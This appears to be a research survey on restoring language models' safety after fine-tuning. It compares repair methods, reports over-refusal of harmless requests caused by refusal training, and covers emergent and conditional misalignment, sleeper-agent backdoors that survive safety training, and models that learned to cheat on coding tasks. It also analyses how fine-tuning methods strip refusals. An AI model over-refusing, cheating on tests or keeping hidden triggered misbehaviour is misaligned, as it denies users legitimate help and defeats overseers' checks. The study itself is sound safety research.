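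However, the theorem only concerns the loss on the repair example, so it guarantees only that the model soon learns to give one particular refusal to one particular request. A model that memorised this refusal and answered every other harmful request would still satisfy the theorem. A model learning a single harmful answer could also satisfy it, and would converge as quickly. Evidence for general recovery has to come from tests on other requests.

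The theorem doesn't show that low rank makes the repair fast, either. Under the same inequality, a standard result for gradient descent gives a bound proportional to ℓ/μ that doesn't depend on *r* or the number of weights. Since *r* is at least 1, the theorem's bound is no tighter than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues also assume the inequality holds for these models without testing it.

### Ten to fifty refusals after harmless training

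*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports repairs of models that had lost their refusals through harmless fine-tuning. The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals, which brought attack success to 0%. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples from the Alpaca dataset then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Training on ten refusals brought it back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, fifty refusals were enough. The repairs used five epochs and batches of eight examples, so ten refusals meant about ten updates, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

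Refusals came back much more fully than general ability. Training all the weights of one Llama version on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut its MMLU score from 66.5 to 30.6, and the repair raised it only to 32.7. Most other scores changed little during the repairs. The exceptions were the scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, of the two fully fine-tuned models that had started with 10,000 extra refusals, which fell by 10.6 and 13.0 points. These changes are measured from the damaged model, so a small change doesn't mean that the repaired model is as capable as the original.

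Starting every answer to a harmful request with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored some refusals without any training. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. This is a diagnostic rather than a practical repair, because the model would also begin its answers to harmless questions with an apology.

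The team took this as evidence that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's safety-relevant information intact but disrupts how that information leads to a refusal. That agrees with the probe results of Cao and colleagues, but the fixed phrase is weak support because base models without any safety training also usually continue a refusal that someone has started for them. The difference between the two Llama versions is more informative, because it suggests that some of the effect of the larger refusal training survived.

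The same caution applies to the team's claim that the final layer causes the switch from refusing to complying. They replaced the damaged model's activations after each layer with those of the intact model. At the final layer, this restored 96.9% of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying. But a model computes its next token almost directly from the final layer's activations, so replacing them would restore close to 100% of the difference wherever in the network the damage lay.

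### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and either part can contain harmful help. Supervised repair therefore trains on both, by raising the probability of a safe reasoning trace *z* and a safe answer *y* together:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x)$$

*STAR-S* (2026) trains with a loss of this kind. Some of its training examples begin with deliberately flawed reasoning that the model has to correct, and the loss excludes the flawed reasoning so that the model doesn't learn to write it.

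Tests of a repair also have to cover both the reasoning trace and the final answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) judge the two separately because a refusal can follow harmful reasoning that the user can read. Reasoning can also make the answers less safe. When they switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models without changing the weights, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes, most sharply in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8%.

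*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested supervised repair on two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. It compared a full set of 40,000 safety examples with 700 selected ones.

| | No repair | 40,000 examples | 700 selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, plain requests (ASR) | 32.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 8B model, jailbreaks (ASR) | 19.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
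| 8B model, MMLU-Pro | 42.7% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| 7B model, plain requests (ASR) | 31.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 7B model, jailbreaks (ASR) | 38.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 7B model, MMLU-Pro | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.7% |

The repair worked against jailbreak prompts, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. However, the jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training examples, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Repair with the smaller set scored a few points lower on safety and one to two points higher on MMLU-Pro.

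To select the 700 examples, Yin and colleagues used a probe that estimates how likely the model is to refuse, based on its activations. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the tokens that close it. They chose the examples with the largest drops, on the theory that the model was set to refuse and then failed to.

The probe may not measure an intention to refuse, though. Its training data paired refusals of harmful requests with ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful content instead. It's also unclear how much the selection helped, because the other sets in the comparison had at least 5,600 examples. A random set of 700 might have done nearly as well.

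These models may also never have had refusals to restore. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from R1, with no documented safety training. R1 had safety training, so the models may have learned some refusals from its samples. Still, part of the apparent repair may be safety training for the first time.

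Safety data that suits one reasoning model may suit another less well. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 curated examples of safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, improved a DeepSeek-distilled model much more than IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny. This is probably because the examples were close to the DeepSeek-distilled model's existing style. Training on two other safety datasets left that model's reasoning scores far lower than before. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having each model write its own safety examples and training it only on those that a safety filter accepts. On Qwen3 models, this gave a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.

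### What a repaired model learns to refuse

Training on refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless requests, because harmful requests also contain harmless words and ideas, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. One of their training requests is for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse it may also refuse its harmless version, a request for the steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

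The experiments used "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which other people had released after removing most of the refusals. The two versions answered 85% and 88% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, so training them to refuse counts as repair here. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request into a harmless one, then paraphrased it in three steps, each further from the original. Before the repair, the Llama model refused 3.6% of the first harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them and 96.4% of the most distant paraphrases. With four fifths of the weight on ordinary helpful answers (α = 0.2), it refused 71.4% of the first rewrites and 45.4% of the most distant paraphrases.

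The two-signal layer from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the refusal example carries the harmful signal at full strength and the ordinary wording signal at half strength, (1, 0.5). Updates that add up to 3 give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

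The layer now refuses harmful content more firmly than originally. But an ordinary question with no harmful signal, (0, 1), scores 1.5 for refusing and 0.5 for complying, so the layer refuses it too. Training on a helpful answer to a similarly worded harmless question would push the second column back.

Xue and colleagues' remedy works this way. They combined the same refusals with either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca or 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, and compared the two mixtures. The table gives the results for the Llama model.

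| | Before repair | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General dialogue refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR on HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

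The Alpaca repair stopped almost all attacks, but it produced a model that refuses to do school mathematics. The 248 matched examples prevented most of that damage with about a hundredth as much harmless data. However, the model still refused a fifth of general dialogue and more than half of the harmless requests that look harmful, and attack success was somewhat higher than after the Alpaca repair. When the team used harmless examples less similar to the triggers, refusals of general dialogue rose to between 55% and 60%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell to about 4%. The trade-off therefore depends on both which harmless examples the trainer adds and how many.

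Xue and colleagues may have underestimated the attack success rates, because they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which a response can contain and still comply. This matters less for the mathematics result, because an apology is a poor way to start an answer whatever follows it.

Zhang and colleagues' single refusal did not cause over-refusal on this scale, since their repaired models kept their mathematics scores. It may have caused a milder form, because the request it refused began with "How can I", as many harmless requests do. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 jailbreak prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from eight open models, as targets for repair. They are concerned that a repair may block the exact prompts in a benchmark but fail on close variants, or may succeed only by refusing harmless prompts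 with similar wording. Testing the single-example repair on close variants of harmful prompts and on similarly worded harmless ones would show whether it restores the original boundary between harmful and harmless requests or only a cruder one.

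## Misbehaviour that survives supervised repair

A repaired model may refuse plain harmful requests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that damaged it. Much of the evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. When they asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

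### How it differs from losing refusals

Emergent misalignment is a different failure from lost refusals, because the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests rather than helping with harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice that suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

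Loss of refusals and broad misalignment can occur separately. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before it was trained on incorrect advice, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, but these came from a few narrow areas, so the model was not broadly misaligned. After that training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did, which suggests that the ordinary model's refusals did not protect it.

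Emergent misalignment can also leave refusal rates almost unchanged. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Averaged over the datasets, the change in each model's refusal rate was between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Harmful answers rose much more in some models. Ministral-3-14B's refusal rate fell by 6.3 points, but its rate of dangerous answers rose by 64% of the maximum possible increase. Presumably it had been answering many of those prompts safely without refusing them, so measuring refusals alone would have missed most of the change.

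*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance.

### Reversing it with a little benign data

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, the misalignment rate on 44 test prompts had fallen to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. (Those updates would use 140 examples, but the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The same number of updates on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

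The reversal was less complete on other measures. Rates of a broader set of misaligned behaviours all fell, but some remained above their original levels after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues think that insecure code activates internal features that represent misaligned characters, which would explain why the damage spreads. If so, good advice on any subject could suppress the misaligned character without removing the habit of writing insecure code.

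In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely repair data has to match the data that caused the misalignment. They built twelve datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), each with good and bad answers to the same prompts. They misaligned a model by training it on the bad answers from one dataset, then trained it on the good answers from another. Most pairings brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts from 29 subject areas, with similar results in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

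Some of the apparent success of realignment may come from the length of the training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

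In their abstract, Rao and colleagues go further and say that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. Their results don't fully support this, since Rao and colleagues still describe the model as realigning soon after the change. The length difference therefore explains the apparent permanence of the repair better than its speed. Length could have mattered because forty long answers contain many more training tokens than forty short ones, or because the model learned a long, cautious style that the later training didn't remove. Length is unlikely to explain realignment in general, because Askin and colleagues' repairs worked across tasks as different as tutoring and summarising.

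A third result is harder to reconcile with the idea that misalignment is easy to reverse. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure code examples. They then trained each model on the same number of correct answers from the same domain. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

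| | Original | Wrong trivia | After repair | Insecure code | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The nano model trained on insecure code did not improve (the small rise isn't statistically significant), and both smaller trivia models remained far more harmful than they were originally. Even the full-size model did not return to its original level.

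The scoring explains part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 320 prompts and scored each prompt by its most harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a low average rate can produce a high score. The prompts were also more provocative, and many asked directly for insults or for help with crime, so the benchmark partly measures lost refusals. The nano models were trained at a twentieth of the learning-rate setting used for the others, which may have weakened their repair. The learning rate doesn't explain the mini model's score, because that model was trained at the same setting as the full-size one.

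### Conditional misalignment after 10,000 benign chats

All these tests used prompts that didn't resemble the damaging data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair separate copies with a single pass through 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chats. The user messages came from a public dataset of requests for help, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

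They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled a hundred answers to each. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, which gives 2,400 answers per condition. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. One condition had no system prompt, and the other had a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

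More benign chats steadily reduced misalignment in the ordinary test. After 10,000, GPT-4o's rate was close to zero (the paper gives both 0% and 0.1%), and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was about the same as before any fine-tuning. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which Dubiński and colleagues describe as ten times higher. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers, even with the coding prompt.

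The other models behaved similarly, although Dubiński and colleagues graph those results without stating the rates. After 10,000 chats, a GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers in the ordinary test but still gave some with the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same even after about 43,000 chats. This also held when the benign data came from Alpaca, and when the cue was a web-application template, a code template or a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

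### How much is left

A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, compared with one or two without the cue. A split of ten to one would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because they come from three training runs and eight questions. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the result was replicated in other models, but the exact rate for GPT-4o is very uncertain.

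The residue is also small compared with the original damage. Dubiński and colleagues propose that narrow training has two effects, a general shift towards misbehaviour and an extra shift when the prompt resembles the training data. One simple way to write this is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bc$$

where *p* is the probability of a misaligned answer, *a* is the general tendency, and *c* is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* is the effect of the cue. Ordinary chats contain no coding cue, so training on them pushes *a* down but puts no direct pressure on *b*.

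The published figures are roughly consistent with this. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code originally gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompt evoked coding, so the cue multiplied the odds of misalignment by about 7. After 10,000 chats, it multiplied them by about 10. The chats made misbehaviour rarer both with and without the cue, but did not make the model less sensitive to it. The comparison is crude because the two sets of figures come from different prompts and the later set comes from only about a dozen answers.

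Mixing the benign chats into the insecure code left far more misalignment than training on them afterwards. Without the cue, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With the cue, it was 25.0% and 43.3% at 90% insecure code, and still 22.3% and 31.2% at 20%. For GPT-4o at 90%, the cue multiplied the odds of misalignment by at least 80. This makes sense if a model that trains on both kinds of data at once can lower its loss by learning to tell them apart, which would make *b* larger. When the benign data comes afterwards, learning the distinction doesn't lower the loss.

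The most alarming published figures mostly concern a defence applied during fine-tuning, and they exaggerate how much misbehaviour remains after a later repair. This is also true of Qi and colleagues' experiment with a planted trigger phrase, because their model learned its refusals and its triggered behaviour at the same time.

### Triggered behaviour after other safety training

Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which more misbehaviour survived a separate round of safety training. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. This matters more in practice than the 0.41%, because nobody planted a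 cue and acting as an agent is an ordinary way to use a model.

In the best-known case, published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a particular cue appears, and found that the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Later replication attempts had mixed results. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, supervised training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the behaviour from the team's own models. Training them to talk like a pirate removed it from the 70-billion-parameter model and one of the 8-billion-parameter models without much loss of ability. The helpful and harmless training did remove it from sleeper agents made by three other groups.

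It is unclear why training on pirate speech works better than training on safety data. It may be because pirate speech changes every answer, including the kind that the trigger controls, whereas a model that already behaves well without the trigger has a low loss on safety data, so the updates are small.

### Whether refusals have the same problem

None of Dubiński and colleagues' eight questions is a harmful request, so the 0.41% does not measure failed refusals. We also can't assume that whatever causes the remaining misbehaviour affects refusals. Rao and colleagues also tested their misaligned models on the harmful requests from StrongREJECT and saw no strong signal.

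Experiments with planted triggers address the question more directly because they measure compliance with harmful requests. The survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues reports that, in Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, some triggered behaviours nearly vanished after one round of realignment, while others kept a high attack success rate after several rounds. The single-refusal repair by Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of triggered compliance from Llama-3.1-8B.

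Refusal repairs may leave less misbehaviour behind than Dubiński and colleagues' benign chats did, because a refusal directly contradicts a harmful answer to a similar request. The benign chats contained no coding tasks, so they never contradicted the insecure code. But refus ­als may work less well if the repair prompts differ in form from the prompts that did the damage. If a customer's harmful examples were all written as database queries and the refusals all answered plain questions, the repair could reduce the model's general tendency to comply but leave it complying with harmful database queries. To test this directly, researchers could damage a model with harmful examples in one distinctive format, repair it with refusals in another, and measure attack success in both.

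### What a clean test can establish

If a model gives misaligned answers at rate *p*, a defender who samples *n* independent answers will find none misaligned with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this probability falls below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*. Finding none in 2,400 answers therefore rules out rates above about 0.13% at 95% confidence, but only for prompts like those in the test. It sets no limit on the rate for prompts that contain a cue the test left out.

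A broader test might include the cue by chance. If a share *q* of the test prompts contain it and the model misbehaves on a share *r* of those, the defender needs about 3/(*qr*) prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. With *q* at 1% and *r* at 0.41%, that is about 73,000 prompts. A defender who knew the cue and put it in every prompt would need about 730. Broad testing finds large residues much more easily than small ones. With *q* still at 1%, a residue as large as the 25% that mixed training left in GPT-4o would take about 1,200 prompts to find, even if the defender didn't know the cue.

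It is hard to guess which cues will trigger misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it adopt Hitler's persona, using a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the resulting models also adopted the persona when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

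The standard questions can also miss changes that appear without a cue. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code left the average misalignment rate across their eight models at 0.00 on the usual eight questions, while discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the largest possible rise. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics answers also gave a rate of 0.00, with a 31% rise in deception.

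Asking a model about itself doesn't reliably reveal misbehaviour that survives repair. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models generally described themselves as more harmful after misalignment and less so after repair, and they suggest using these self-descriptions as a warning sign. But in the smaller models, the self-descriptions improved after repair while the answers to the harmfulness benchmark stayed bad, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

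A company that runs a fine-tuning service is best placed to detect and repair this misbehaviour because it has the customer's data. It can match its safety questions to the format, subject and system prompt of that data, and add benign examples in the same format to the repair. A firm that adopts someone else's model can't do this and has to rely on broad tests or on signs inside the model. One such sign is an internal feature that Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona", which became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on their misalignment test was still 0%. A natural next step would be to measure that feature in models that have gone through a repair like Dubiński and colleagues', with and without the coding prompt.

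## Repair with preference training and reinforcement learning

Supervised repair gives a model examples of what to write, while preference training also gives it examples of what not to write. Each preference example has a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For repair, the chosen answer would ideally be a refusal and the rejected answer a harmful one. SFT on the refusal also makes the harmful answer less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, but it doesn't target that answer specifically. Preference training can directly lower the probability of a particular harmful answer. This requires harmful answers to train on, which a damaged model will readily produce.

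In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write example answers. Developers often use it to make models safe in the first place, but there is hardly any evidence on how well it restores refusal after harmful fine-tuning.

### What the rejected answer adds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref. Its loss for a request *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r* is

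$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where *g*(*y*) is the rise in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and β sets how closely the model should stay to the reference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both started. The reference is usually the model as it was before this round of training, which in a repair means the damaged model. That helps to preserve the model's abilities, but it also ties the repaired model to the damaged one.

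Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no reference. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a user asks a damaged model for a phishing email, and assume for simplicity that each answer is a single token. The model gives the refusal a probability of 0.10, the rejected harmful email 0.60, and other answers the remaining 0.30. Training could produce model A, which gives the refusal 0.50 and the harmful email 0.10, or model B, which still gives the refusal 0.10 but lowers the harmful email to 0.02. With β and λ both at 0.1, the losses are as follows.

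| Loss | Damaged model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ORPO | 2.57 | 0.70 | 2.32 |

DPO gives A and B the same loss because the ratio between the refusal and the harmful email changed thirtyfold in both. In A, the refusal became 5 times likelier and the harmful email 6 times less likely. In B, the harmful email became 30 times less likely, but the model refuses no more often than the damaged model did. Most of B's probability has moved to answers outside the pair, which could be evasive or could be the same harmful email in other words. B is an extreme case, since DPO's updates make the refusal likelier as well as making the harmful answer less likely, but the loss doesn't rule it out. ORPO clearly favours A because its loss includes an SFT term.

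### Six methods as attacks

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* compares six fine-tuning methods, first for removing refusals and then for restoring them. Four of them (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) use the SFT loss and train a small set of added weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, AdaLoRA gives more capacity to the weight matrices that matter most, and IA3 only learns to rescale activations. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, use the same LoRA settings as each other.

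The team damaged four models with 390 questions in 13 categories of harm, then tested them on 1,900 other questions. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and their verdicts agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. The table gives attack success rates, including those from a further test in which SFT changed all the weights.

| | Original | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO | SFT, all weights |
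|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 74% | 68% | 76% | 52% | 41% | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 78% | 76% | 73% | 56% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| GLM-4-9B | 25% | 75% | 64% | 49% | 34% | 43% | 69% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 9% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 23% | 80% | 51% |
| Average | 29% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 36% | 42% | 75% | 71% |

ORPO was the strongest attack on average, but only because of its results on Gemma 2. On the other three models, SFT on all the weights averaged 78%, LoRA 76% and ORPO 74%. Gemma 2 resisted the four lighter SFT methods, but not SFT on all the weights.

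### The same methods as repairs

The team damaged Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in each of the six ways above, then tried all six repair methods on every damaged version. The defender doesn't know how the attacker damaged the model or with what data, much like a firm that adopts someone else's model. The repair data came from two public preference datasets, with one sample of 950 examples in 19 categories from *safe-rlhf* and another of 500 examples in 10 categories from *hh-rlhf*.

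DPO was generally the strongest repair for Llama, except on versions damaged with LoRA or QLoRA. This exception matters because LoRA is a very common way to fine-tune a model and was among the most effective attacks on Llama. The other five repair methods reduced harmful answers by similar amounts on versions damaged with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO. On versions damaged with IA3 or DPO, which had lost less of their safety, some repairs made the model answer more harmful questions than before.

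DPO also reduced Llama's utility the most with the *safe-rlhf* data, measured as the average of four general benchmarks. SFT did not always preserve utility better, though. With *hh-rlhf*, a LoRA repair of the version damaged by IA3 cut average utility from 77.5 to 55.8. The team attributes this to weaker instruction-following, because Llama models trained with LoRA often did not follow the answer format that the benchmarks require. Gemma 2's utility barely changed under any repair.

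Repair sometimes made Gemma 2 less safe. Only harmful fine-tuning with ORPO had seriously damaged its safety, so most repairs were extra safety training on a model that still refused nearly all harmful requests. In those cases, repair with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO raised the attack success rate. After harmful fine-tuning with ORPO, repair with LoRA, QLoRA, DPO or ORPO restored some refusals, but no method restored them all.

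This may be due more to the data than to the methods. In preference datasets of this kind, the chosen answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one, so it isn't necessarily a refusal or even safe. SFT and ORPO train the model to imitate that answer, which could easily make a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests worse. DPO trains the model only on the difference between the two answers, so a mediocre chosen answer should do less harm.

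If that is right, the experiment doesn't show that DPO would beat SFT on clean refusals. Zhang and colleagues brought a badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B to 0% by repairing it with a single well-chosen refusal, a far better result than any preference repair has shown on that model. The choice of dataset also mattered a great deal in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. With *hh-rlhf*, the four SFT methods lowered attack success by at most 20 percentage points on Llama versions damaged by LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. *safe-rlhf* worked better, which the team attributes to its larger size and wider coverage. The categories of harm that a repaired model still answered also depended mainly on the repair data, and much less on the method or the model.

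### Why ORPO attacked better and DPO repaired better

The team attributes this asymmetry to differences between the attack data and the repair data. In the attack data, the refusals are similar and the harmful answers are specific, so ORPO can suppress the refusals through its preference term and teach the harmful answers through its SFT term. DPO has no SFT term, so it lowers the probability of refusing without teaching the harmful answers, as in model B above. In the repair data, the safe answers are diverse, and the team argues that SFT and ORPO overfit to their wording while DPO learns a more general preference for safety.

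The team tested part of the first half of the explanation by applying the logit lens to one harmful question. This technique reads a model's intermediate layers as if each were about to produce the next word. In the original Gemma 2, words of apology appeared from layer 27 onwards, and they still appeared after the LoRA attack. The DPO attack replaced them with words of hesitation, such as "not" and "sure", and the ORPO attack replaced them with words for the harmful content. This fits the explanation, but the team tested only one question, and the logit lens doesn't show what causes the answer. The comparison with SFT on all the weights shows that ORPO's success against Gemma 2 didn't come from changing more of the model.

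The half about repair is untested. The team didn't apply the logit lens to repaired models or compare DPO with the other methods on repair data of varying diversity. If diverse data give DPO its advantage, that advantage should shrink when every chosen answer is a plain refusal, which would be simple to test. The SFT methods also used nearly seven times the learning rate of the preference methods. This could account for some of the difference between DPO and SFT, but not for the difference between DPO and ORPO, which used the same rate.

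### Five rounds of damage and repair

The team also damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row, using ORPO for both. After each step they merged the new LoRA weights into the model, so each repair was applied on top of all the earlier damage. With *safe-rlhf* as the repair data, each attack left the model a little less harmful than the previous attack had, and each repair left it a little more harmful than the previous repair had. The team suspects that the harmfulness scores would eventually settle somewhere in the middle. Utility declined modestly.

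With *hh-rlhf*, the first repair only lowered attack success from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, neither the attacks nor the repairs moved the rate much from about 77%. The best repairs came from reusing the 390 attack questions with refusals as the chosen answers. Even these repairs did not return the model to its original state, and the scores after damage and after repair again drew closer together.

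Only a defender who holds the attack data can repair a model this way. The results suggest that a company with its own original model should start each repair from that model where it can, instead of repeatedly repairing the same copy. However, the results come from one model and one method, and SFT or DPO might not cause the same drift.

### Why reinforcement learning can stall

A common form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* answers to each prompt, and a judge gives each answer a reward *r*. Training then uses the advantage of each answer,

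$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a refusal earns 1, a harmful answer earns 0, and the model writes eight answers to a harmful request.

| Group of eight | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each harmful answer |
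|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals, 4 harmful answers | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 refusal, 7 harmful answers | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 harmful answers | – | 0 |
| 8 refusals | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are harmful, each earns 0, which is also the mean, so the rewards don't train the model to refuse. They would have no effect if all eight answers were refusals, either. If only one answer were a refusal, training would strongly reinforce it.

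If the model refuses a request with probability *p*, the chance that the group contains both kinds of answer is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

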